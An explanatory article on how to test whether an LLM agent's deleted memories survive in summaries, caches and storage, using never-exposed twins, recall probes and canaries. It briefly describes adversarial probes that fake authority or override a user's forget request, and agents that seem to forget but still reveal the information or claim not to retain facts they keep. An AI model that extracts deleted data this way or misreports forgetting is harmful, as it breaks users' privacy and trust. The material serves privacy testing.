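# Testing whether deleted memories still influence a language agent's behaviour

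## What can remain when an agent's memory is deleted?

A language agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps by reading messages, calling tools such as a search engine or a calendar, and acting on the results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, typically stay fixed after release. So what a user says on Monday can reach a conversation on Friday only if other software carries it there. Agents do this with a memory store, which consists of text, vectors and notes kept outside the weights and read back into later prompts.

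Users sometimes want part of an agent's memory deleted, perhaps because they shared something confidential by mistake or because the information is out of date. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) adds the concern that an agent with access to tools could leak the information to outsiders. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation also gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to demand that companies delete their personal data. Research has paid less attention to forgetting stored state than to retrieving it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works, of which 66 dealt with forgetting and 269 with retrieval.

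One command can delete a memory entry, but showing that the agent no longer uses the entry's content is much harder, mainly because the agent has usually written the same content elsewhere by then.

### How the store fills up

Suppose a user tells a household assistant that the gate code is 6192 and that it must never book Tarn Couriers (an invented firm). The software saves the message. When a later message arrives, the software searches the store for related entries, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It copies the best matches into the prompt, and the model reads them with the new message and answers. A model call also writes new entries, such as an extracted fact, a correction to an older fact or a summary of the session. The software adds these to the index, so later searches include them too.

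The last step matters most for deletion. Old entries sit in the prompt while the model writes new ones, so "memories are written from memories" (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026). *Forget the Lineage*, the paper quoted here, distinguishes source records, which hold something from outside the agent, such as a user's message or a tool result, from derived records, which the agent produces from other records, such as a summary, a fact, a profile entry or an embedding.

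In the household example, the assistant writes a summary that evening: "User gave gate code 6192 for deliveries and does not want Tarn." A week later it retrieves the summary while updating the user's profile, which now reads "Deliveries: gate 6192, avoid Tarn." Then the user deletes Monday's message. The target is the content the user wants gone, in this case the code and the courier rule. Residue is anything that still carries information about the target, or influence from it, after the deletion. The summary and the profile entry are both residue, and the assistant wrote the profile entry from the summary without going back to the deleted message.

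The two halves of the target, the code and the courier rule, call for different tests. A tester can check recall of the code by asking for it and comparing digits. To check whether the rule still affects the assistant's actions, the tester can ask it to arrange a delivery and see which firm it books, since it might avoid Tarn without ever mentioning the rule.

Derived records are numerous, and users seldom request them. In experiments by Ameur and colleagues, one model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 real ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a user request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found, in a larger sample of 7,051 memory updates, that under 5% followed a direct command from the user. Someone who deletes a message therefore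 often does not know what other records there are to delete.

### Where residue can sit

Deleted information can remain in derived records, such as summaries, and how much remains depends on the model that writes them. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 14 of 35 planted secrets, and the secret's topic for 22. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted long chat histories with canaries, random strings that are practically impossible to guess. They then deleted the canaries from the raw records only. In a store that also kept summaries of key facts, questions still recovered the string from the summaries in about 20% of cases, about the same as without deletion. The rate was low because summarising had already dropped most of the strings. Recovery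 fell to zero when the deletion also rewrote, redacted or dropped the affected summaries.

An agent's own replies are also derived records. Ohrimenko gives the case of a user who mentions living in Paris and later removes every message that matches "Paris". The agent's later replies still contain enough to work out the city. A short context window does not prevent this. In a second example, the model saw only the last five messages, but the user's location still reached its eighth message because an intermediate reply had carried it forward after the original dropped out of view. Commercial products behaved similarly in her tests. When a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's "Saved memories", Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but the fact came back in the same conversation because the chat history still contained it.

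Some derived records do not resemble notes. Ding and colleagues list cached prompts, memories shared by several agents, and procedural skills (stored routines that an agent reuses) among the places where a fact can survive. For example, a saved routine for booking deliveries might omit Tarn from its list of firms, and a search of the store for the user's instruction would not find that routine.

Deleted data can also remain in the storage beneath the records. Deleted rows can linger in a database's free pages, deleted vectors in index files, and both in backups made before the deletion. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory package, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its own history table. Providers also deliberately keep copies for a time. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's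 view immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already de-identified. These copies put the user at risk if the provider's data is stolen or a backup is restored. They will not normally show up in the agent's answers, because nothing puts them into a prompt.

Deletion is harder when records imply the target without mentioning it. Suppose one note says that the gate opens with the last four digits of the landline, and another lists the landline. Neither note contains the code, but together they reveal it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built 456 secrets of roughly this kind into long conversations. The single best piece of evidence was never enough to answer a question about the secret, but the combined evidence was enough for 96–99% of the secrets. *MemCut* counts a secret as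 forgotten only if the deletion removes every turn that states it and at least one turn from every minimal combination that implies it. Each secret had about sixteen such combinations, and breaking them all took only three deletions on average and never more than five. The right turns are hard to find, however, because the evidence is spread over about eight sessions and may share no wording with the deletion request.

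The session in progress can hold the target too. An agent that is halfway through a task has compressed summaries of earlier turns, plans for tool calls it has not yet made, and a key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate computations so that it need not reprocess the whole text for each new word. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, model this with a simple recurrence:

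R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t; θ)

The state R_t after step t depends on the whole previous state, the new observation o_t and the fixed weights θ. Once an observation has introduced the target, every later state may depend on it, and deleting a row in the memory store does not change a state that the agent has already computed. This matches the measurements, in which deleting the stored record left the rate of leakage in the running session unchanged, at between 0.86 and 1.00 across three sets of tasks.

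An agent's memory loop usually cannot change the model's weights, but the provider can, by training on chats and stored memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that, for personal accounts, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a particular setting is on. A code that entered training this way could remain in the weights after every entry in the store had been deleted. The weights also hold whatever the model learned before its first conversation with the user. If newspapers had reported Tarn's lost parcels, a model trained on those reports might avoid the firm without any instruction.

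The agent may also have written 6192 in places that belong to other people, such as a furniture shop's delivery form or a calendar invitation to a neighbour. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that taking a tool away from an agent does not erase the files, messages and service records it already produced with that tool. If an outside service confirms that it received a deletion request, that does not verify that it removed the data.

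### Unlearning from weights and deleting from text

The idea of testing for leftovers comes from machine unlearning, the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that, unlike a row in a database, a training example cannot be cleanly located among a model's parameters and deleted. The reference solution is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is often prohibitively expensive for large models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with models retrained this way. A procedure achieves exact unlearning if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as the retrained models. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions, measured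 over either the models' weights or their behaviour.

Many unlearning methods do not meet this definition because they only stop the model from producing certain outputs. A small amount of further training can bring back content that the model seemed to have lost, which is known as the relearning problem. This recovery would be unlikely if the weights had kept none of the content.

An external store makes part of the problem much easier. Conversations do not update the model's weights, so an operator can list and read the stored records and remove any of them exactly. Yao and colleagues argue that exact unlearning is also possible for a running agent if the operator has logged its inputs and can replay the session without the data to be forgotten, but that it is rarely possible for a large model's weights.

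Whereas a training example affects the weights only during training, a memory entry can produce a new derived record each time the software retrieves it. A deletion request that arrives after a month therefore has to cover more records than one that arrives after a minute. Operators can track derived records by storing their lineage, meaning the entries each one was written from, but many existing stores do not do this.

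### Suppression, removal and three different aims

Suppression means that the agent stops mentioning the target although the target is still in its memory or context. ChatGPT, for example, has a control labelled "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information without deleting the original source. Some memory systems have a similar effect because they imitate human forgetting by ranking old entries progressively lower. Ding and colleagues note that the right query can still retrieve such an entry.

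An agent can appear to have forgotten information that it is only suppressing. When Yao and colleagues instructed an agent to forget something, it seemed to comply when asked a single question that resembled its normal task. But when tested with a set of six probes, questions designed to draw the information out, the same agent revealed it every time.

People are confused over whether a deletion "worked" partly because they have different aims. The narrowest aim is to remove a record, which an inspector can check by looking in the store. The deletion of Monday's message in the household example passes this check. Product controls mostly remove records from one location at a time. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it, and OpenAI tells users to clear the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps separately.

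Whether a deleted fact can still be recovered depends on who is looking for it. After Zhang and colleagues deleted only the turns that stated a secret, along with everything derived from them, the assistants answered noticeably fewer questions about it. But when the researchers gave the surviving evidence directly to the same model, it recovered 85–99% of the secrets. The assistant's own search had failed to bring that evidence together, and a differently worded question might succeed.

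Removing all influence means that the agent behaves as if it had never received the target. The natural comparison is with a never-exposed twin, an otherwise identical agent whose history lacks only the target. This standard applies to what the agent does as well as what it says. In one test by Yao and colleagues, an agent still acted on a revoked preference in 80% of episodes after its source text was redacted, although it never produced the forbidden string.

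Removing all influence of a deleted message can still leave its contents obtainable, so the aims do not quite form a sequence in which each includes the one before. Suppose the user wrote the two notes about the landline independently of Monday's message. A never-exposed twin would hold the same notes and could work out the code from them. To make 6192 unobtainable, the user would have to give up at least one note that has nothing to do with the deleted message. Bogen and colleagues make a parallel point about weights, noting that a company could retrain an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman and the model might still draw something very like him.

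The courier rule can also mislead a tester into thinking that a deletion failed when it worked. If the store legitimately keeps the user's complaint about a lamp that Tarn broke, the assistant may keep avoiding Tarn after a flawless deletion, and its twin would too.

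## What should the agent be compared with after deletion?

If the household assistant books a firm other than Tarn after deleting Monday's message, the courier rule may have survived, or the other firm may have been cheaper. To tell which, a tester needs to know what the assistant would have done if the user had never mentioned Tarn.

Researchers who study unlearning in weights have the same problem, so they compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues for a different goal, but still describes the retrained model as the field's de facto gold standard. Without this comparison, a tester might wrongly assume that fewer correct answers about the deleted data are always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers. In that case, a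 model that refuses every question about the data scores lower than the retrained model but matches its behaviour less closely than a model that also gives partly correct answers.

If an agent's weights are fixed, a tester can rerun its history without the deleted memory instead of retraining a model. This produces a never-exposed twin, which serves the same purpose as the retrained model. This kind of comparison predates language agents. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) proposed a "leave no trace" rule for any organisation that collects personal data. After a deletion, the organisation's memory and its communications with everyone else should look as they would if the user had never supplied the data.

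### The definition

Yao and colleagues made the twin precise for agents. They start from their recurrence for the agent's state, R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t; θ). Suppose a session has T steps and the target z first arrives in the observation at step τ. The counterfactual stream of observations differs from the real one only at that step:

o_t^{−z} = o_t for t ≠ τ, and o_τ^{−z} = o_τ with z taken out

If Monday's message read "The gate code is 6192, never book Tarn, and the sofa comes on Friday", the twin receives only "The sofa comes on Friday". Running this stream through the same F from the same starting state gives the twin's states, R_t^{−z}. A deletion procedure U is exact if

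U(R_T, z) = R_T^{−z}

The agent must end in the same state its twin would be in. An assistant that has also lost the sofa's delivery date fails this condition, so deleting too much is a failure, as is deleting too little.

Exact equality makes sense only if the model is deterministic. Many models choose their words partly at random, and then even two runs of the same twin can end in different states. For that case Yao and colleagues require the agent's future behaviour to follow nearly the same probability distribution as the twin's:

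D(P(· | U(R_T, z)), P(· | R_T^{−z})) ≤ ε

D is some measure of distance between distributions, and ε is the largest gap the tester will accept. The definition leaves the choice of D open. A popular alternative from work on weights, which *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses, bounds the ratio of probabilities instead. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

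and the same with X and Y swapped. Let X be the behaviour of the agent after deletion and Y that of its twin, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If the twin avoids Tarn in 36% of bookings, the agent must avoid it in roughly 33% to 40%.

The counterfactual stream changes only one observation. If the user repeated the code on Thursday, the twin agent would still learn it then, so a tester has to remove from the stream every message that the deletion request covers.

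### How much work has to be redone

The agent and its twin start from the same state and receive the same observations before step τ. Given the same state and observation, F produces the same next state, so by induction their histories are identical up to step τ − 1 and don't need to be recomputed.

Every state from step τ onwards may have been influenced by the target, although much of what the agent writes there may not have been. A weather lookup at step 90, for example, probably does not depend on a gate code. But to certify this, an operator would have to know which parts of the state the model used at each step, and a record of what the prompt contained does not show that. Yao and colleagues prove that, without this knowledge, the items produced before step τ are the largest set anyone can certify as independent of the target.

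This gives a lower bound on the number of calls of F that exact deletion needs. Suppose a session has T = 100 steps and the target arrives at step τ = 80. The procedure has to produce the twin's state after step 100, and the latest stored twin state is the shared one after step 79. Each call of F advances the twin by one step, so the procedure needs at least T − τ + 1 = 21 calls, compared with 100 if it started again from the beginning. If the target had arrived at step 5, the minimum would be 96, and the shared history would save only 4 calls.

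The bound describes the worst case for procedures that can only read stored records and states or run F. It counts steps, not computing time. When a step's text would not change, reading it back in takes less computation than generating it again. Yao and colleagues reach the minimum by restoring a saved state from just before the target and replaying the later observations without it. Deleting something from January in December would still require replaying eleven months of observations.

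If the store puts only a few retrieved entries into each prompt, another option takes less computation. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which past messages went into the prompt for each reply. When it deletes a message, it also removes every reply that had the message in its prompt, every reply that had one of those replies in its prompt, and so on. It does not rebuild what it removes, so in the household example the evening summary would disappear along with any mention of the sofa, whereas the twin would have a summary that mentions the sofa and omits the code. When Yao and colleagues tried a similar procedure, the agent stopped leaking the target, but its actions still differed from the twin's.

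Deleting less, however, can leave detectable traces. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed only an exchange's own entries from memory, and an attack could still distinguish the resulting memory from one that had never stored them.

### Why passing tests does not prove equality

If the agent after deletion and its twin are in the same state, no later test can distinguish them. Given the same question, and the same random numbers if the model samples, F produces the same answer and the same next state for both, so they also respond identically to the next question, and so on. This is also true of relearning tests. If the twin needs three digits of the gate code as a hint before it produces the fourth, the agent does too, so the savings are zero.

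An agent can match its twin on every question a tester asks and still hold a record that contains 6192, because the tester can ask only finitely many questions and none of them may retrieve that record. If the agent reveals nothing in 60 trials, and those trials are a random sample of the questions users ask, the true rate of disclosure could still be almost 5% at the 95% confidence level. The trials are even weaker evidence about kinds of question the tester did not think of. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines unlearning in weights as a game in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model, but an experiment can try only a few adversaries.

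An agent could even behave like its twin indefinitely while a backup that nothing reads still holds the target. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, prefer to constrain the stored state, because a service that only had to behave properly could later publish the state it had kept at the moment of deletion.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) object to any comparison of final models. They showed that different datasets can produce the same weights, so a company could leave its model unchanged and argue that it might have arisen without the deleted data. They conclude that only the procedure a company followed can support its claim of unlearning.

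The same coincidence can occur in an agent. A summary that reads "User discussed deliveries" might come out the same whether or not the user gave a code. This is harmless for the agent's future behaviour, since an agent in the same state as its twin will act as the twin does, however it got there. The objection has more force when an operator offers a clean-looking state as proof of deletion. Garg and colleagues note that nobody can prove deletion in general to an outsider, because the operator could have made a secret copy.

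### Three arms instead of two

A tester who cannot compare states has to compare the behaviour of three groups of agents with otherwise identical histories. Agents in the kept arm receive the target and keep it. Agents in the deleted arm receive it and then go through the deletion. Agents in the never-exposed arm, the twins, never receive it. The figures below are invented and assume 100 simulated households in each arm.

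| Behaviour | Memory kept | Memory deleted | Never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the gate code when asked | 92 | 23 | 0 |
| Books a firm other than Tarn | 96 | 81 | 36 |
| Knows when the sofa comes | 90 | 88 | 91 |

The never-exposed arm shows what happens without the target. It controls for lucky guesses, public knowledge, ordinary preferences and legitimate records such as the complaint about the broken lamp. Here, 36 of the twins avoided Tarn for reasons unrelated to the user's rule, so it would be wrong to attribute all 81 bookings that avoided Tarn in the deleted arm to the rule.

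The kept arm shows that the agent stored the target in the first place and that the test can detect it. It also gives a scale for what remains:

(deleted − never exposed) / (kept − never exposed)

The fraction of the effect that remains after deletion is 23/92, or 25%, for the code and (81 − 36)/(96 − 36), or 75%, for the courier rule. The deletion removed most of the agent's ability to repeat the code but only a quarter of the rule's effect on bookings. The fraction becomes unstable when agents that kept the memory and agents never exposed to it have similar rates. The 23 disclosures are still failures even if the fraction is low. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct reconstruction after deletion as a disclosure whatever the control agents do.

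Recent benchmarks tend to include only two of the three arms. Saleh and colleagues compare deleted with never-exposed agents, and acknowledge that they would need a kept arm to work out what share of the retrievable information survived. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare deleted with kept agents. Their control conversations replace the user's request to forget with small talk of similar length.

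Xie and colleagues added the kept version because a useless system could otherwise get a perfect score for forgetting by never storing the target, wiping its whole memory, or refusing to answer. They credit a system with forgetting an item only if it could produce that item in the kept version. LangMem, a memory system running on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, correctly answered only 22% of the questions about the targets when it hadn't been asked to forget anything. Without the kept version, it would have received credit for forgetting most of the rest.

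A tester can detect wiping and refusing only by also asking about things the user did not want deleted. Xie and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash such questions with the entire conversation in its prompt. It got 81 of them wrong, and in 66 of those cases it gave a blanket reply that it did not have the information.

A tester should word the deletion request without the information to be deleted, or delete the record directly. A request such as "Forget that my gate code is 6192" would give the twin the code, and it can also put the code back into the tested agent's memory store. In the simplest retrieval system that Xie and colleagues tested, the software stored the request like any other message.

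### Where a twin is hard to build

A single run of each arm shows very little, because an agent's behaviour varies randomly between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran clinical agents five times on each task with identical inputs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a typical amount of randomness (a "temperature" of 0.7), the agent ordered tests or treatments in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. On average, two runs of the same task disagreed 78% of the time. Two identical never-exposed agents could disagree just as often. The tester therefore has to repeat every arm many times, and count as residue only the disagreement between deleted and never-exposed agents that exceeds the disagreement among never-exposed agents.

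Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take its top-ranked word, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this made runs on their own machine exactly repeatable. Shared servers are less predictable because they process requests in batches, and a change in batch size can change how they carry out the arithmetic, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab eliminated the effect and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but its method cut throughput by about 60%.

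Users create a different problem because they respond to what the agent writes. Suppose the assistant asks on Wednesday, "Should I give the plumber the gate code too?" and the user answers, "Yes, that one." The twin would never have asked, so the user's reply would make no sense in its conversation. Yao and colleagues leave all later observations unchanged and acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover human turns that would have gone differently. Researchers can avoid the problem by scripting the user's side of the conversation, but this makes the test less realistic.

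The same choice arises for other people's messages. Cohen and colleagues imagine that Alice posts on a public notice board, Bob copies her post, and Alice then deletes hers. Their counterfactual removes Alice but keeps Bob's messages exactly as he sent them, including the copied text. They object that the "leave no trace" rule of Garg and colleagues is too strict here, because it would forbid any service on which people can read each other's posts. The approach of Cohen and colleagues seems more workable for most agents, though it means that a twin can legitimately hold the target, for instance if a neighbour emails the assistant to confirm the gate code.

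Actions that the agent has already completed should be treated similarly. Suppose the assistant booked another courier on Tuesday because of the rule. The twin might have booked Tarn, but deleting the rule does not undo the booking. The proof that replay is exact assumes no such actions after step τ. During a replay, Yao and colleagues simulate tools with real consequences instead of running them, since otherwise the assistant might book a second courier. A reasonable twin here would know that the booking exists but have no record of the user's reason for it.

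A tester usually cannot copy or replay the state of a commercial service, so the twins must exist before the test begins. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes a precedent from advertising research, a tool called AdFisher that randomly assigned fresh simulated browsers to different treatments, such as visiting particular webpages, and recorded the ads each one saw. It ran them all on one machine so that location and hardware would not differ. A tester could likewise open new accounts with an AI service, assign them at random to the three arms, and run the arms at the same time so that an update to the model affects them all.

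Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, did part of this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They created accounts for two invented people with unusual personal details, then questioned the agents with memory switched on and again after deleting everything. All five still disclosed some details after the deletion. The study had no never-exposed arm, but the unusual details partly make up for this because a model is unlikely to guess them. Unusual details would not solve the problem for the courier rule, because an agent with no rule will still sometimes choose another firm.

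None of these methods can produce a twin of an account that someone has used for two years. The closest available evidence is how often deletion failed on new accounts with similar histories.

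## Can questions bring the deleted content back?

A tester who cannot inspect an agent's memory store can still ask the agent for the target. These questions are called recall probes, and the recovery rate is the share of trials in which the agent reveals the target in response to them after deletion.

Each probe should run in a new session, so that anything the agent knows about the target has to come from its memory store. Ohrimenko reproduced the Paris example in Gemini, where a user can delete individual prompts. Gemini's earlier replies stayed in the chat and still pointed to the city, so a question in that chat would have tested the transcript as well as the store. Xie and colleagues ask every question in a new session and prevent the agent from saving its answers. A saved answer from one successful probe could put the target back into the store, and later probes would recover the new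 copy.

### Wording the questions

An agent may fail to answer one question about the target and then answer another. These examples all concern the gate code:

| Kind of probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | What is my gate code? |
| Paraphrased | Which number does a driver type in at the gate? |
| Indirect | Write delivery instructions for my address. |
| Multi-step | What will the people bringing the sofa need to type in on Friday? |
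| Reverse | What do I use the number 6192 for? |
| Yes-or-no | Is my gate code 6192? |

Adversarial probes put questions like these in a misleading context. The questioner may falsely claim authority or try to override the user's request to forget.

Researchers who study unlearning in model weights use many of the same types of question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes reverse questions to check whether a model has lost a fact or only avoids stating it when someone names the topic. For example, a model might decline to say how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, yet answer "Challenger" when asked which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

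Reverse and yes-or-no questions contain the target, so an agent can seem to remember it just by going along with the question. To rule this out, a tester can check how often twin agents that never saw the target say yes, and how often the agent whose memory of it was deleted says yes to a wrong code.

The tester also has to decide how to combine the results. *Cascade* (2026) rewords each of 400 questions into eleven prompts of five kinds and averages the success rates of the five kinds. *Forget Narrowly* counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the questions about it reveals it. If one kind of wording recovers every fact and the other four recover none, the average is 20%, but under the stricter rule the model has forgotten nothing. The stricter rule is closer to what someone protecting a secret cares about, but each added question makes it harder to pass.

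No single wording works best in every case. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried to recover facts that models had supposedly unlearned from their weights, and across five unlearning methods, multi-step questions generally succeeded more often than single-step ones. Chen and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked for random strings in agents' stored messages, before deleting anything. With GPT-4o-mini, a direct question retrieved the string in 66% of trials, and a general question about what the agent remembered retrieved it in 49%. An adversarial instruction never worked on GPT-4o-mini, which refused it, but retrieved the string from Gemma 3 12B in 56% of trials. A tester who tried only the adversarial instruction on GPT-4o-mini might have concluded that the agent's memory was empty.

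### Secrets that nobody could guess

A correct answer is evidence of residue only if the agent could not have produced it another way. A four-digit gate code is a weak target because a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and many people choose codes that are easy to guess. Testers therefore often plant canaries, which are made-up details that the agent is very unlikely to guess.

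In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced canaries to measure what language models memorise from their training data. They inserted a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" into the training text, then compared the probability the model gave this sentence with the probabilities it gave the same sentence with other nine-digit numbers. In one experiment, the model rated the inserted number the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. This comparison can detect memorisation even if the model never writes the number in a reply. People testing agents usually see only the reply, so they search it for the exact string.

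Chen and colleagues use canaries of the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", with about 5.6 billion possible values, so an agent that reproduces one must have got it from somewhere in the test. Scoring is simple because a program can search the reply for the string, and nobody has to judge what the reply means. With a good canary, the recovery rate among never-exposed twins should be zero. Running some twins is still useful, because a canary in their answers would reveal a mistake in the experiment, such as a question that accidentally includes it.

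The drawback is that people usually ask an assistant to forget something like a diagnosis or an address rather than a random string. An agent can reveal a diagnosis without using any of the user's words. A search for exact text would miss this, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It would also miss a reply that gives three of the four digits of the gate code.

Canaries can also make summaries look safer than they are. When Chen and colleagues replaced stored messages with one-sentence summaries, Gemma's recall of facts that depend on an exact name or number fell from about 40% to 32%, while its recall of facts that can be reworded barely changed, from 44% to 43%. A summary that drops a session token may well keep "User has diabetes", so the survival rate of canaries probably underestimates that of ordinary secrets.

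Tests that use ordinary secrets need another way to score answers. Xie and colleagues use a language model as the grader, and a human annotator agreed with its grades on 98 of 100 sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option differs from the right one in a single detail. The tested model may decline to answer, and it gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the options in both orders. It never got credit when it had no access to the memories.

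A tester with access to the store can also check what it retrieves, rather than what the agent answers. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) issues a deletion command, queries the store, and checks the top ten results for strings that should and should not be there. Three stores that used no language model to interpret commands passed between 63% and 68% of 385 difficult cases. Stores of this type passed at most 5% of the cases in which the same identifier appeared with different capitalisation, spacing or separators. If the user had written the gate code as "61-92", a command to delete 6192 might leave it in place. This check finds entries that a cautious model would decline to repeat, but it cannot show whether a model could work out the target from what remains.

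### Deleting the message but leaving the summary

Saleh and colleagues used canaries in AfterDeleteBench to measure how often a direct question recovers a code after software has deleted the source record but left a summary in place. They invented 200 users, each with a structured code as the target. In their "forget world", the store receives the code, the software adds a summary of everything in the store, and it then deletes the source record. The "clean world" is the never-exposed twin, which goes through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code.

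For each user i and world w, R is 1 if the submitted answer matches the code exactly and 0 otherwise. The recovery difference is the average gap between the two worlds over all N users:

ΔRec = (1/N) Σ (R_{i,forget} − R_{i,clean})

A single direct question to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recovered the code for 136 of the 200 users in the forget world and none of the 200 in the clean world. ΔRec was therefore 0.680 (95% confidence interval 0.615 to 0.745). For a second set of 200 users, with unfamiliar wording and vocabulary, ΔRec was 0.640, again with no recoveries in the clean world. When the store kept no summaries, deleting the record reduced recovery to zero.

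The figure is high largely because the software wrote the summary by joining the text of all the records word for word, and then put everything left in the store into the prompt. Deleting the source record therefore left its full text in the summary, where the model could still read it.

Even so, the model missed 64 of the 200 codes. It recovered none of the 50 codes that the experimenters had split across several records, but 91% of the other 150. The overall recovery rate would have been higher if the experimenters had split fewer codes.

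More elaborate questioning added little. A fixed script that could ask up to ten questions raised ΔRec from 0.680 to 0.735, and two strategies trained by reinforcement learning did exactly as well as the script. Across repeated runs of all the strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question. By contrast, the agents that Yao and colleagues had instructed to forget passed a single ordinary question but failed a set of six. Repeated questioning probably helps more against suppression than against a summary that someone forgot to delete, because an agent with such a summary has not been told to withhold it.

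### Rebuilding a code from its parts

Saleh and colleagues tested whether an agent can recover a target only if a complete copy survives, as the failure on split codes might suggest. They used codes made of a region, a word and a number, told the model the rule for joining the parts, and varied what remained in the store. The table gives the range of recovery differences across three small models (Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3), each tested on two sets of 104 users.

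| What remained in the store | Exact codes recovered |
|---|---|
| The complete code | 54–100% |
| All three parts in separate entries | 62–99% |
| Nothing derived from the deleted record | 0% |
| The region and the word, but not the number | 0% |

Separate parts were thus enough when the model had all of them and the method for joining them. The model didn't have this help with the split codes in the main experiment, which may be why it never recovered them. A search for the complete code would have found nothing in the stores that held only parts, so finding nothing this way is poor evidence of deletion.

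On one of the two sets, Qwen recovered 82% of the codes from their parts but only 54% when the store held the complete code, which contains at least as much information. Recovery rates therefore depend partly on how the model handles the text, so they cannot be used to rank stores by how much of the target they hold.

When the number was missing, no model produced the whole code, but between 66% and 100% of the replies still contained the region. An exact-match score of zero doesn't reflect these partial disclosures. A tester should count them separately, because an answer that gives the first three digits of the gate code leaves only ten possibilities.

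In the third row, the software had used complete lineage records to delete every summary written from the source record and rebuild those that also drew on other records. Complete lineage made that result almost inevitable, and Saleh and colleagues describe it as an idealised upper bound on what such a deletion can achieve. They separately measured whether an agent that recovers a code writes it back into the store.

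### Comparing ways to delete

Real summaries leave things out. Chen and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and compared five deletion modes to see which ones reached the summaries. Their Forgetting Residue Score starts with a store M that contains a canary c. A deletion mode turns it into a new store M′, and the testers ask direct, indirect and adversarial questions about the canary:

M′ = forget(M, c, mode)

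FRS_t = E[AER_t(M′, c)]

AER, the adversarial extraction rate, is the share of canaries that the agent reproduces word for word. The subscript t shows which part of the store the canary came from, raw messages or summaries, and E is the average over the test cases. The headline score is the higher of the two values, so an empty set of raw messages cannot offset leaks from the summaries.

The scores below are for Gemma 3 12B on 50 chat histories. One column is for a store of raw messages and the other for a store that condenses them into key facts.

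| Deletion mode | Raw messages | Key-fact summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Remove the string from the raw text only | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Clean the raw text and rewrite affected summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove the string everywhere and drop empty entries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replace the string everywhere with a redaction mark | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.22 with key-fact summaries when the deletion covered only the raw text, so the result does not depend on one model.

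The "no deletion" row is a kept arm. Recovery from summaries was 0.21 in that row and still 0.21 after deleting only the raw text. If never-exposed agents would recover none of the strings, this deletion left 100% of the recovery intact, so a score of about 20% does not mean that the deletion mostly worked.

The zeros also call for some caution, because the software had the exact string and could search for it everywhere. A user who asks an assistant to forget a diagnosis does not list every phrase in which the diagnosis appears.

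The questions also could not detect everything that remained. The mode that cleaned only the raw text did not recompute the embeddings, so the store kept vectors calculated from messages that still included the canary. The score for raw messages was still zero because the software puts text, not vectors, into the prompt. Chen and colleagues leave tests of embeddings and caches to future work.

### Asking the agent to forget

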